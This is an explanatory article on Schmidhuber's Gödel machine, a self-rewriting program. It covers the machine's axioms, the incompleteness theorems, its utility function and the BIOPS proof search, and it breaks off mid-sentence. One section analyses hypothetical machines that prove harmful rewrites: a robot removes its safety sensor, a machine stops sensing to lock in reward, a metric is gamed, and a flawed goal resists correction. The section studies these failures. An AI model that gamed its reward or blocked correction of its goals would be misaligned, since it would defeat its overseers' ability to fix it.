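# The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the rewrite is better

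## What a Gödel machine is and the logic it rests on

A Gödel machine is a design for a computer program that rewrites its own code only when it has a mathematical proof that the rewrite serves its goal better than carrying on unchanged. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, published the design in 2003. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 built mathematical formulas that refer to themselves and used them to find limits on what axioms can prove. The design consists of definitions and theorems. People have tried to build a Gödel machine, but nobody has produced a full implementation.

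### A solver and a searcher on one computer

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts from an ordinary computer that runs once, for T time steps, and performs one elementary operation per step. The computer receives inputs from an environment and sends outputs back to it, and some of the inputs count as reward. Everything the computer stores at a given moment is one string of bits. The software is part of that string, so a running program can overwrite any of the software, including itself.

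The initial software has two main parts, which LessWrong's entry *Gödel machine* calls the solver and the searcher. The solver acts on the task. It can be any existing learning program, and nobody expects it to be very good. The searcher runs alongside it and looks for improvements. It starts from the axiom system A, a set of formal statements describing the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the goal. From these it produces pairs, each containing a candidate program called switchprog and a proof about it. When a proof establishes, roughly, that running switchprog now is worth more than leaving the software alone, the computer runs switchprog. That program may then replace the solver, the searcher, the axioms or all three. It cannot change a few things that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the incoming data.

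In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It doesn't have time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can quickly prove that a small change to its plans, leaving now, is better than keeping its current plan. It can then work out the route on the way. Other rewrites might change how much computing time the solver and the searcher each get. If the environment rewards repeating one action forever, the machine might even delete its searcher as a waste of time.

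Most learning systems change their behaviour with experience, but the rule that governs the change stays as a human wrote it. In a Gödel machine, that rule is also code the machine can rewrite. Gödel machines are usually compared with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent, which generally needs unlimited computing power and, according to a LessWrong entry, cannot alter its own search code. Schmidhuber proposes AIXI(t,l), a version with limits on running time and program length, as a Gödel machine's first solver, since no real computer could run AIXI itself. The LessWrong entry is slightly off in giving AIXI as the first solver.

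### Where the idea comes from

IDSIA issued the first report on 25 September 2003, and Schmidhuber revised it up to a fifth version in December 2006. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), the journal article published in March 2009, keeps the same design and most of the wording. The earlier text allows the machine to modify its axioms to speed things up, and the article makes explicit that the machine may do so only if the change is provably useful according to the old axioms.

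The idea of self-improving machines is older than the Gödel machine. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Gödel Machine*, a Serious Science lecture for a general audience, Schmidhuber presents the design as a formal version of Good's remarks "in a certain sense". That qualification is fair, because the design adds an exact criterion for when a program should take a step of self-improvement but does not predict how many steps there will be or how fast they will come, which was the subject of Good's argument.

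Schmidhuber points out in the lecture that any conventional computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right software, and that such a machine can compute nothing other computers cannot. The 2006 text ends with the first question a builder would ask, which is what useful theorems to supply as extra axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

### Axioms, proofs and truth

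A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and inference rules, which produce new statements from earlier ones. A proof here means a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements in the list by a rule.

Arithmetic gives a small case. Write 0′ for the number after 0 and 0″ for the number after that, and take two axioms for addition:

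x + 0 = x

x + y′ = (x + y)′

The first two axioms imply that 1 + 1 = 2. With x = 0′ and y = 0, the second axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The first axiom gives 0′ + 0 = 0′, so 0′ + 0′ = 0″.

A proof can be checked by comparing symbols, without knowing what a number is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* requires, by definition, that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given list is a proof. Finding a proof, however, can take arbitrarily long. The Gödel machine relies on this difference, since it uses its computation to search for a proof and has a reliable way to check one.

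Unlike truth, provability depends on which axioms a system has. The two addition axioms belong to Robinson arithmetic, a weak system with seven axioms. It proves 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on for each particular number, but it cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x, even though this is true. If the principle of induction is added (if something holds for 0, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for one, then it holds for all), the proof takes a few lines. Similarly, a rewrite of a Gödel machine may be an improvement but have no proof from A, in which case the machine never makes it.

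A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Suppose a robot's axioms state that its battery lasts a hundred hours, when it actually lasts ten. If nothing else in the axioms conflicts with this, the system is consistent but not sound, and a proof with no errors could still lead the robot to start a fifty-hour trip.

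Inconsistent axioms are worse. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a Gödel machine with such axioms could prove that any rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber's main theorem about the design assumes that A is consistent. The battery example suggests that a builder should also want A to be sound.

### A program that contains its own description

The searcher has to prove things about the software, which includes the searcher itself. So the axioms must describe a program that contains those same axioms. At first sight this looks like an infinite regress, in which each description contains another.

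Schmidhuber deals with the worry in a sentence, by observing that software can include a program that prints that very software. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, once as instructions and once as data. It works in English too:

Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Following the instruction produces exactly that line. The line contains a copy of only its first half, and following the instruction supplies the rest. Programmers call such a program a quine, and every general-purpose programming language allows one. A complete self-description can therefore be finite, and even short.

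### The two incompleteness theorems

Gödel had applied a similar device to mathematical statements. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this list of formulas is a proof of that formula" became a claim about numbers. A formal system for arithmetic can then prove things about its own proofs. For any such system F, Gödel's method yields a sentence G that F proves is equivalent to the statement "F has no proof of G".

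Suppose F proved G. The proof would be a finite list of formulas that could be checked within F, so F would also prove that G has a proof. By the equivalence, F would then prove the negation of G as well as G itself. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true, because it is equivalent to the statement that no such proof exists. To rule out a proof of the negation, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence.

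The first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system that can handle a modest amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. This doesn't mean that certain truths are beyond all proof, though people often read it that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can always add the unprovable sentence G as a new axiom and "prove" it in one line. The enlarged system then has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so on without end.

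The second theorem is that such a system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. F can formalize the argument above, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

If F is consistent, adding the axiom "F is inconsistent" causes no contradiction, because it could do so only if F could prove its own consistency, which it can't. The enlarged system is therefore consistent even though one of its axioms is false. An engineer might catch the mistake about the robot's battery by measuring, but this false axiom is about what can be proved, and no contradiction will ever reveal it.

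Neither theorem applies to some weaker systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which can settle every question in its language. But such a system can't serve as the A of a Gödel machine because it is too weak to describe what arbitrary programs do. Both theorems apply to any A strong enough to describe them. The first means that A may be unable to prove some true statements about the machine and its world. The second means that A cannot prove its own consistency, which becomes a problem when a program has to assess a successor that will act on proofs from the same axioms.

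### What "better" means

The proof has to show that a rewrite is better, so the goal needs a formal definition. Schmidhuber typically uses expected utility, meaning the average of the possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is everything the computer currently stores, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and T is the last step of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value under μ, a probability distribution over how the environment may behave. μ need not be specified exactly, as long as it belongs to a known set of distributions. The machine can also have other goals, such as the best worst-case outcome or the most reward per unit of time, if they can be written formally.

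Suppose a program earns 1 unit of reward per step. A proposed rewrite takes 1,000 steps, during which the program earns nothing. Afterwards, the program has a 90% chance of earning 1.1 per step and a 10% chance of earning 0.5, for an average of 1.04. If 100,000 steps remain, the expected reward is 1.04 × 99,000 = 102,960 with the rewrite and 100,000 without it, so the rewrite is better. If 20,000 steps remain, the rewrite lowers the expected reward from 20,000 to 19,760. The break-even point is 26,000 remaining steps.

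So the merit of a rewrite depends on how much time remains, and the time the machine spends searching and switching counts as time lost. The example also shows that proofs can be useful in an uncertain world. "The expected reward is higher" is a mathematical statement that one can prove from axioms about the probabilities. Even with such a proof, this rewrite leaves the machine worse off one time in ten.

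### What O() notation hides

Computer scientists usually compare methods by how their running time grows with the size n of the problem. A running time is O(n²) if, for all large enough n, it stays below some fixed constant times n². The notation leaves out the size of the constant, which is sensible when constants are modest but can mislead when they are huge. A method that needs 10^1000 × n steps has a better order of growth than one that needs n² steps, but it is faster only when n is above 10^1000, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

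A method is O()-optimal if it is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor. Several earlier general problem solvers have guarantees of this kind, including Leonid Levin's universal search and Hutter's AIXI(t,l), but Schmidhuber puts their hidden constants at typically far more than 10^1000. These solvers can never remove the slowdown because their search procedures are fixed. A Gödel machine can rewrite its own searcher to reduce the constant if it proves the rewrite worthwhile, since its utility function counts every step. However, the initial searcher is also only O()-optimal, and it has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed.

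## Writing the machine, its environment and its goal as axioms

A Gödel machine can prove things only about what its axioms describe, so its builder must first specify, in a formal language, how the hardware works, what software the machine starts with, how the world may respond and what counts as success. The hardware description is long but fairly routine. The world and the goal are harder to describe, and a mistake in either description can lead the machine to damage itself even if its proof is correct.

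### The machine as a string of bits

Schmidhuber writes s(t) for everything the machine stores at step t, and Env(t) for the state of the world around it. The builder may not know the length of the machine's life, T, in advance. A fixed function F, built into the hardware, turns each stored state into the next:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

F describes only the machine. The set-up has no equivalent function for the environment, because Env(t) may depend on chance as well as on the machine's earlier outputs. The axioms include whatever the builder knows about how Env(t) is produced.

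Four parts of s have names:

- *time* holds the number of the current step. It starts at 1 and the hardware increases it every step.
- *x* holds the input from the environment. It can change only after a program has executed an instruction that requests input.
- *y* holds the output, such as a control signal for a robot.
- *p* holds the software. At the first step this is p(1), which contains the original solver e(1) and the original searcher.

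A rewrite cannot touch *time* or *x*.

The usual goal is the utility function u from the previous section, the expected sum of rewards from the current step to T. The expectation is taken over T as well as the rewards, so actions that prolong the machine's life can raise u. The builder doesn't have to know μ, the distribution over how the environment may behave, but has to specify a set M that contains it.

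Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that will run for 100 years and might prove that it should spend ten of them building itself faster hardware. If it now receives one unit of reward a year and would receive none while building, it must average more than 100/90, or about 1.11, units a year over the remaining ninety to increase its total reward. To prove that it will, the machine needs axioms about what its environment allows it to build.

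### The six classes of axioms

**Hardware axioms** describe F. One of Schmidhuber's examples concerns the instruction pointer of a 64-bit processor, the number that gives the memory address of its next instruction. The first 64 bits of s, read as a number, hold this pointer. Under this axiom, at any step after the first and before the last, if the pointer equals n, where n is above 0 and below 2^64 − 1, and bit 65 is 0, then the pointer equals n + 1 one step later. Bit 65 signals a jump to another address, and the upper limit on n keeps the pointer from overflowing.

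A complete description of a processor needs many such statements, and mistakes are easy to make. In the 2005 conference version of the design, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, the sentence introducing this axiom describes the pointer as increasing by 64 each time, while the formula adds 1. This mistake is harmless because a proof searcher would use only the formula, but the same mistake in the formula would give the machine a false axiom about its own processor.

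Real processors also make errors. Schmidhuber suggests that the most realistic version of the machine would have probabilistic hardware axioms. Its theorems would then hold only with some probability, and the procedure that checks proofs would have to account for this.

**Reward axioms** set the cost of each computing instruction and each physical action, and the value of particular inputs, such as the signal that a robot has bumped into an obstacle. They also define the total value of a life, for instance as the sum of all its rewards and costs. Schmidhuber's example assumes that only external inputs can change bits 17 and 18 of s. Write R(t₁, t₂) for the reward collected between steps t₁ and t₂. Then, for any t₁ earlier than t₂:

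if bits 17 and 18 are 11 at step t₂, then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3

So the total goes up by 3 at a step where those two bits are both 1.

**Environment axioms** restrict the inputs that may follow from the machine's outputs. They define the set M.

**Uncertainty and string-manipulation axioms** supply the ordinary mathematics: arithmetic, calculus, probability theory, statistics and rules for handling strings of bits. Together with the hardware and environment axioms, they let the machine prove statements about its future, including how probable an uncertain event is. In Schmidhuber's sample theorem, if certain bits of storage and input have certain values and more than 15,597 steps remain, then for every μ in M there is a step among the next 15,597 at which a particular input pattern will appear with probability above 0.998.

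**Initial-state axioms** give the contents of s at step 1, in statements such as "bits 7 to 9 were 010". The searcher can use them to reconstruct the program that contains it, including the axioms.

**Utility axioms** define u. The reward axioms assign values to single events, and u specifies what the machine should maximise, such as the expected sum of those values or their worst-case sum.

All of these axioms come from outside the machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate the design with the same six classes and treat the axiom system and the utility function as parameters that someone else supplies. They also point out that the axioms are stored in memory that the machine can rewrite, so their protection is "evaluative rather than structural". The machine can change the axioms its builder wrote, but only after proving from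 the old ones that the change is useful.

### How observations become theorems

The axioms cannot contain the inputs the machine will receive during its life. The machine handles these with an instruction called state2theorem, which copies the current contents of some part of s into the proof as a new theorem with a time attached. For example, if a program calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9, the instruction might add the theorem that those bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The instruction uses the 5,555 steps in between to run its checks and read the clock.

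The machine accepts such a line without deriving it from earlier lines. This is reasonable because the hardware has just produced the state the line describes. It can also save a lot of work, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

Reading s takes time, and some parts of it change while a program reads them. Suppose a four-bit counter stands at 0111 and a program reads it from left to right. The program reads the first 0, the counter advances to 1000, and the program reads the other three bits as 000. The result is 0000, a value the counter never had during the reading. If this went into the proof as a theorem, it could contradict what the hardware axioms imply about the counter, and the machine's proofs would then be worthless.

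The instruction pointer is a worse case, because the reading program itself moves the pointer with every instruction it executes. Schmidhuber's instruction therefore starts with a fixed check of whether the requested bits could change while it reads them, and does nothing if they could. The hardware could also copy its fast-changing variables into a reserved area at regular intervals, so that programs can at least read recent values. This doesn't cover every case, because the bits to be read may include the reading program's own temporary variables. The machine can sometimes deduce what it cannot read, for instance by using the code to work out where the pointer must have been at a given step. It can neither read nor deduce some other values, a limit Schmidhuber compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

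### How much to assume about the environment

The design leaves the environment axioms almost entirely open. Schmidhuber lists several options, from very weak assumptions to very strong ones, and the choice largely determines what the machine can prove.

Under weak assumptions, M contains every probability distribution that a computer program could calculate from the history so far. A builder can also include distributions that a program can only approximate, by revising its answer until it eventually settles. Such a broad set is likely to contain the true environment, but its members have very little in common. If a rewrite would change the machine's output in some situation, M includes an environment that gives high rewards forever after the old output and none after the new one. The rewrite is a mistake in that environment, so the machine cannot prove that it is better under every μ in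 M. A rewrite that only reduced computation, leaving every output and its timing unchanged, could still be provably better because the reward axioms penalize computation. Proving that any other rewrite is better requires further assumptions.

One such assumption is that the environment is a deterministic program drawn from the Speed Prior, a distribution Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 that gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. This doesn't specify which environment the machine is in, but it gives each possibility a weight, and there is a computable way to make nearly optimal predictions from those weights. Schmidhuber's example is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and searches for hidden petrol depots. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends after at most 100 years, or earlier if it runs out of petrol or falls off a cliff. The drawback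 is that the prior favours simple surroundings, so the robot may give too little weight to a danger that takes a lot of computation to predict.

A stronger assumption, common in machine learning, is that the current input always identifies the state of the environment. Researchers have proved many theorems about this case, and a builder could supply them so that the machine doesn't have to prove them itself. But the assumption fails when the input leaves out something important, as when a robot's camera shows identical corridors on two different floors.

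The strongest assumption is that the builder knows exactly how the environment will behave. This makes proofs easiest, because there is no uncertainty to reason about. It is realistic for some purely mathematical tasks. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine receives a network of points and has a fixed time to find a short closed path through all of them. Its only reward, given at the end, is 1 divided by the length of the best path found. No further input arrives, so there is almost no environment to describe. For a robot in a building, axioms that claimed complete knowledge of the environment would be false, but the machine would still reason from them as if they were true.

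### Valid proofs of harmful rewrites

Suppose a robot has 10,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward for each metre it travels. Its solver spends one step in ten checking a sensor for drops in the floor and moves one metre in each of the other nine. One environment axiom is that the floor has no drops. The searcher considers a rewrite that takes 100 steps and removes the check. Under the axioms, the robot would earn 9,000 without the rewrite and 9,900 with it. The proof is short and valid, but the axiom is false, because there is a stairwell 500 metres ahead. The old solver would have gone round it and earned about 9,000, while the new one falls in and earns 500.

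A false axiom can also do damage if the robot keeps its sensor. Suppose the axioms also state that the sensor is always right, and the sensor then reports a drop. State2theorem adds that report to the proof, where it contradicts the axiom about the floor. Schmidhuber notes that probabilities avoid this problem, because a prediction with probability below 1 need not contradict an observation that goes against it. A careful builder might therefore write that each metre of floor has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a drop. That prevents the contradiction, but it doesn't stop the robot from falling down the stairwell, because a risk that small takes less than 100 units off the rewrite's expected reward, which is still far higher than the current program's.

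The false axiom can also be about the machine itself. In the mailing-list discussion *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a solver that keeps pressing a button that delivers the equivalent of a nasty electric shock. Doubling the solver's speed would double the number of shocks, which is no improvement. But if the builder had included an axiom that the solver works, the machine could prove that the faster version is better. Such an axiom is tempting because it makes it easy to prove that speed-ups are improvements, and it would be true of a good solver.

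Even if every axiom about the world is true, the goal may be wrong. Schmidhuber's example of a reward axiom adds 3 at every step where bits 17 and 18 are 11. Suppose those bits belong to the input x, which stays the same until a program requests new input. A machine that requests input at every step and gets 11 one time in ten earns 0.3 per step on average, so with 3,000 steps left it can expect about 900. If it deleted every request for input the next time 11 arrived, the bits would stay at 11 and it would earn 3 at each remaining step, or nearly 9,000 in all. A robot that made this change would stop sensing its surroundings. Schmidhuber offers the axiom only to illustrate the notation, and adding the condition that a new input has just arrived would fix it. But the difference between rewarding the arrival of an input and rewarding the current value of the bits is easy to miss, and a program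 that searches systematically for provable gains is well suited to finding it.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a case where the damage builds up over several updates. A program has ten tasks, and its measured score is the number it solves before a time limit. The first version can solve all ten, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task to count, but unable to solve one of the remaining slow ones. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. The example doesn't depend on self-reference or an adversary. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the measured score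 would have no reason to run these longer evaluations.

Schmidhuber addresses the worry that the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises huge rewards. He answers that it can't, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to the present function. This is a good answer if the present function is right, but if it is wrong, the same rule makes the mistake hard to correct, because a corrected function will usually look worse by the standard of the faulty one. Wei Dai raised this problem in the 2004 discussion, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in reply. He warned that the axioms might contain bugs that the machine would be unable to fix, and gave a carelessly defined utility function as an example.

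The following year Dai extended the point to mathematics in a post called *mathematical reasoning*. The first solver will often depend on an open mathematical conjecture, whether or not its author noticed. The machine cannot abandon that assumption unless it can prove the conjecture false, because otherwise it cannot prove that doing so won't lower expected utility. A human programmer could abandon it on a strong suspicion that the conjecture is false.

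### Can anyone axiomatise the real world?

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at IDSIA, thinks proofs are the wrong foundation for a machine that has to act in the world. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), a Future of Life Institute profile, quotes him as saying that "we cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity" and cannot foresee which environments the machine will end up in. His project summary adds that the assumptions behind such proofs also describe the constraints people want to impose inaccurately and incompletely. He prefers machines that make small, reversible changes and keep the ones that experience supports.

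Schmidhuber had answered an earlier form of this objection in 2006. He argued that formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world because the builder can include the standard axioms of probability and define utility as an expected value. People already prove theorems about learning methods in random environments, and a machine could do the same. He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that the real world may not be computable. Physicists write about uncountably many real numbers in finite strings of symbols, and proofs about such objects may still identify a good strategy. Where they don't, he said, humans have no fundamental advantage over the machine.

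This addresses Steunebrink's complaint about incompleteness, since a builder who doesn't know whether the floor has drops can include both kinds of building in M. It helps much less with the complaint about inaccuracy. M may leave out the world the machine is in, and correct reasoning about probabilities won't reveal the omission, just as it didn't reveal the error in the robot's one-in-a-million axiom.

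The formula for u takes an expectation under μ, which is unknown to the machine even if M contains the true environment. Hutter writes in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* that decision theory solves the problem of acting rationally under uncertainty if the environment's probability distribution is known. When it is unknown, the builder has to add something, and that choice affects which rewrites the machine makes.

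Suppose M has two members, μ₁ and μ₂. Under μ₁ the present software would earn 100 and the rewritten software 90. Under μ₂ they would earn 60 and 80. If the proof has to hold for every member of M, the machine keeps its present software, because the rewrite would earn less under μ₁. If the machine compares worst cases, it makes the change, because the rewrite's worst case is 80 and the present software's is 60. If the builder supplies a prior, meaning a probability for each member of M, the rewrite is better whenever μ₁ has a probability below two-thirds. Schmidhuber's axioms can express any of these rules, but he doesn't choose one in his text.

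Requiring a rewrite to be better under every μ is the safest of the three in one respect, since it never allows a change that lowers expected reward, provided M contains the true distribution. But it also blocks most learning. Schmidhuber expects a Gödel machine to carry out experiments when their expected benefits outweigh their drawbacks, even if some turn out to be unnecessary. This rule forbids an experiment if it is a waste of time under even one member of M. A prior allows such experiments. AIXI uses one to form a weighted sum over all the distributions in M. Hutter has shown that, for some classes of environment, the average reward of an agent using such a mixture eventually approaches what it would have earned if it had known μ from the start. In those classes, the weights stop mattering in the long run, but a Gödel machine may make its most important rewrite early in a life of limited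 length, when the weights matter a great deal.

With a very broad prior, the expected value may not exist. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) considers an agent whose hypotheses about its environment include every computable function. If the agent's utility function has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined under some assumptions, one of which he admits may not be plausible. A builder can avoid this by capping both the reward per step and the length of the machine's life, which keeps u between fixed limits.

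Expected reward may be impossible to compute even when it exists, and Moser and colleagues point out that a limited lifetime is not enough to make it computable. They also assume a finite number of possible actions and observations, computable probabilities and rewards that are all rational numbers, and a cap on computation per step. The possible futures then form a finite tree, so a program could in principle calculate the expected reward by summing over them. Without these assumptions, deciding which of two exact expected values is larger can be an undecidable problem. A Gödel machine can sometimes manage without the exact values, because it needs only a proof that one is larger. It would be enough to prove that the rewrite's minimum possible value is greater than the present software's maximum possible value.

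## Searching for proofs about one's own code

The searcher has to prove from the axioms that some rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber has it test proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. Listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one would also work eventually, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit, so the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

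### Why search for programs

Long proofs are often repetitive. In Robinson arithmetic, the weak system from the first section, the obvious proof that 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 goes through 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on. It has about two thousand lines, and a search by length would try more than 2^2,000 shorter strings of bits before reaching it.

A program can write the same proof with a loop that repeats two steps a thousand times. If the program is twenty instructions long, and each is one of the 73 instructions in the programming language of Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), there are 73^20, or about 2^124, possible programs of that length. That is still far too many to test, but far fewer than 2^2,000. A program that writes the two-million-line proof of 0 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 would be hardly any longer.

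Testing programs that write proofs is no faster than listing proofs directly when the proof has no pattern, because the shortest program that writes it is about as long as the proof. But it is slower by at most a constant factor, because one of the programs tested is a short one that lists all proofs by length, and this program gets a fixed share of the time.

### The instructions that build a proof

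A proof technique can read any part of the machine's storage, including recent inputs and the searcher's own code. It can write freely only in a scratch area. To build a proof, or to propose a rewrite, it has to call special instructions:

- **get-axiom(n)** adds the n-th axiom to the end of the proof. The technique computes n, so it can pick the axiom it needs from an endless list.
- **apply-rule(k, m, n)** takes two lines already in the proof, numbers m and n, and adds whatever follows from them by inference rule number k. If the rule doesn't fit those lines, the searcher stops the technique.
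- **delete-theorem(m)** removes the m-th theorem to free storage. Later steps can no longer use it.
- **set-switchprog(m, n)** copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog, the candidate rewrite. The technique therefore writes both the rewrite and the proof about it.

There are two others: state2theorem, which the previous section described, and check(), which tests whether the latest theorem justifies running switchprog.

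The first section's proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three calls. Two to get-axiom retrieve the two instances of the addition axioms, and one to apply-rule substitutes one instance into the other.

No sequence of these calls can record an invalid step. The proof starts empty, and each line added is an axiom, an observation of the machine's storage, or a statement that follows by a rule from earlier lines, so check() only needs to look at the last line.

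The same fact makes it safe for a technique to delete a line after using it, because the conclusions still follow from the axioms. But the remaining lines may no longer form a complete proof, so anyone auditing the machine's decision later would need a separate record of the deleted ones. This protects only against errors in reasoning. The false axiom about the stairwell would enter a proof through get-axiom as easily as a true one.

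### BIOPS step by step

Schmidhuber calls his search procedure BIOPS, for bias-optimal proof search. It starts with a probability P(w) for every proof technique w. In the simplest case all K instructions of the language are equally likely, and a technique of l(w) instructions has

P(w) = K^(−l(w))

The techniques are self-delimiting, meaning that each program determines where it ends and no complete program is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

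The search runs in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, BIOPS does the following for every technique w with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i):

1. It runs w until w halts, causes an error or has used 2^i × P(w) steps.
2. It undoes whatever w wrote in the scratch area.

Each new phase doubles the time limits, admits less probable techniques and runs the earlier ones again from the beginning. If the searcher saves the old contents of each storage cell the first time a technique changes it, undoing the changes takes at most about as long as running the technique. A technique can interrupt the search only by calling check().

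Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, the runs in phase i take at most 2^i steps in total. All the phases through phase i therefore take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps, or fewer than twice that if the undoing is counted.

The main theorem about BIOPS concerns a family of proofs whose difficulty is measured by a number k. Suppose some technique w, which nobody needs to know in advance, can produce a proof of difficulty k within f(k) steps, no matter when it starts. Then BIOPS produces such a proof within O(f(k)) steps.

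The technique finishes no later than the first phase i in which 2^i × P(w) is at least f(k). In that phase, 2^i is less than 2f(k)/P(w), because otherwise the previous phase would have been long enough. The search through the end of that phase takes fewer than 2^(i+1) steps, which is less than 4f(k)/P(w). Including the undoing doubles this bound to 8f(k)/P(w). P(w) does not depend on k, so 8/P(w) is a constant.

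The condition about starting times is there because a technique can read inputs and the clock, so it may write different proofs at different times. The theorem doesn't cover a technique that works only on the inputs from a particular time.

It is also a weak guarantee for a machine that needs one particular proof, because for a single problem any finite delay counts as a constant. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, offers bias-optimality as a more practical standard, because it applies to a single problem and a fixed amount of time. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for every total search time T_total, it solves every problem r that has a solution p with

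t(p, r) ≤ P(p | r) × T_total / n

Here t(p, r) is the time needed to create and test p on problem r, and P(p | r) is the probability the searcher gave p at the start. If n = 1, the searcher is called bias-optimal, and it delays no candidate longer than the candidate's probability warrants. BIOPS is 8-bias-optimal by the count above.

This definition has no hidden constant, but it takes as given the initial probabilities (the "bias" in the name). If the builder's choice of language makes the right technique extremely improbable, a bias-optimal search will still take an extremely long time to find it.

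### A search that takes 75,000 years

Suppose the technique that would prove the first useful rewrite has probability 2^(−50) and takes 2^20 steps, which is about a million, or a millisecond on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. BIOPS first tries the technique in phase 50, for a single step. In phase 69 it gets 2^19 steps, half of what it needs, and in phase 70 it finishes. By the end of that phase, BIOPS may have spent about 2^71 steps, which would take the same computer some 75,000 years, not counting the undoing.

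With 73 equally likely instructions, a program of about eight instructions has a probability of 2^(−50), so a probability this small isn't unusual. Assuming each program needs 2^20 steps, the table gives the phase in which BIOPS completes programs of different lengths and the most time it may have spent by the end of that phase.

| Instructions | Phase | Time spent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 52 days |
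| 6 | 58 | 18 years |
| 7 | 64 | 1,200 years |
| 8 | 70 | 75,000 years |
| 10 | 82 | 300 million years |

The actual times would be shorter, because many programs stop with an error long before their limit. Still, each extra instruction multiplies the time by about 73. If every program used its full allowance, a machine with a life of 100 years would get no further than the end of phase 60, even if it did nothing but search. It would find the six-instruction program but not the seven-instruction one. The O() theorem holds for every row of the table.

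Schmidhuber relies on the machine to overcome this limit by rewriting its own searcher, BIOPS, which proof techniques can prove theorems about just as they can about the rest of the software. A rewrite might change the probabilities assigned to proof techniques. If it raised the probability of the technique in the example from 2^(−50) to 2^(−30), a new search would complete that technique in phase 50, within about 26 days. Schmidhuber expects changes like this, or faster versions of single subroutines, to be more common than rewrites that abandon proof search altogether. He argues that the limits of O()-optimality may no longer matter after one useful rewrite.

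But BIOPS has to find the proof for that rewrite at its original speed, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do so within the machine's lifetime. If every useful rewrite needs a technique as improbable and slow as the one in the example, a machine that runs for 100 years will probably still have its original searcher at the end. The proof may also be hard to write in so few instructions, since it must show that the new probabilities will help in future searches.

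The builder can improve the odds by choosing better initial probabilities. In many languages an opening bracket must follow WHILE, so the bracket can have probability 1 there and not lower the probability of the whole program. An instruction can also be a large piece of software. Schmidhuber mentions theorem provers as possible building blocks, if the searcher can interrupt them, and eight instructions that include a call to a good theorem prover could achieve much more than eight simple ones. In his 2006 survey *New Millennium AI*, he acknowledges that a practical Gödel machine probably requires a thoughtful choice of initial axioms and initial searcher.

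### Levin's search, HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l)

BIOPS is an application of universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms for the same problem. If a computer runs both in parallel and stops when one of them finds the answer, it takes at most twice as long as the faster one alone. Levin's method does this with all programs, and gives a program p of l(p) bits a share 2^(−l(p)) of the time. It finds a solution within

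2^(l(p)) × (the time p needs, including the time to check its answer)

for every program p that solves the problem. The method works well only if answers are quick to check. The factors of a large number are, because the computer can multiply them together. The value of a way of behaving is not, because the machine might have to spend its whole life trying it out. A Gödel machine avoids this difficulty by searching for proofs, which are usually quick to check even when they concern a whole lifetime.

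Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, took a different approach to answers that are hard to check. His algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, starts from a formal specification of the function to compute. It spends 10% of its time listing proofs by length, looking for programs that provably compute the function within a provable time limit. It spends another 10% working out those limits for the current input x, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far. If p is any program with such a proof and t_p(x) is its time limit, HSEARCH finishes within

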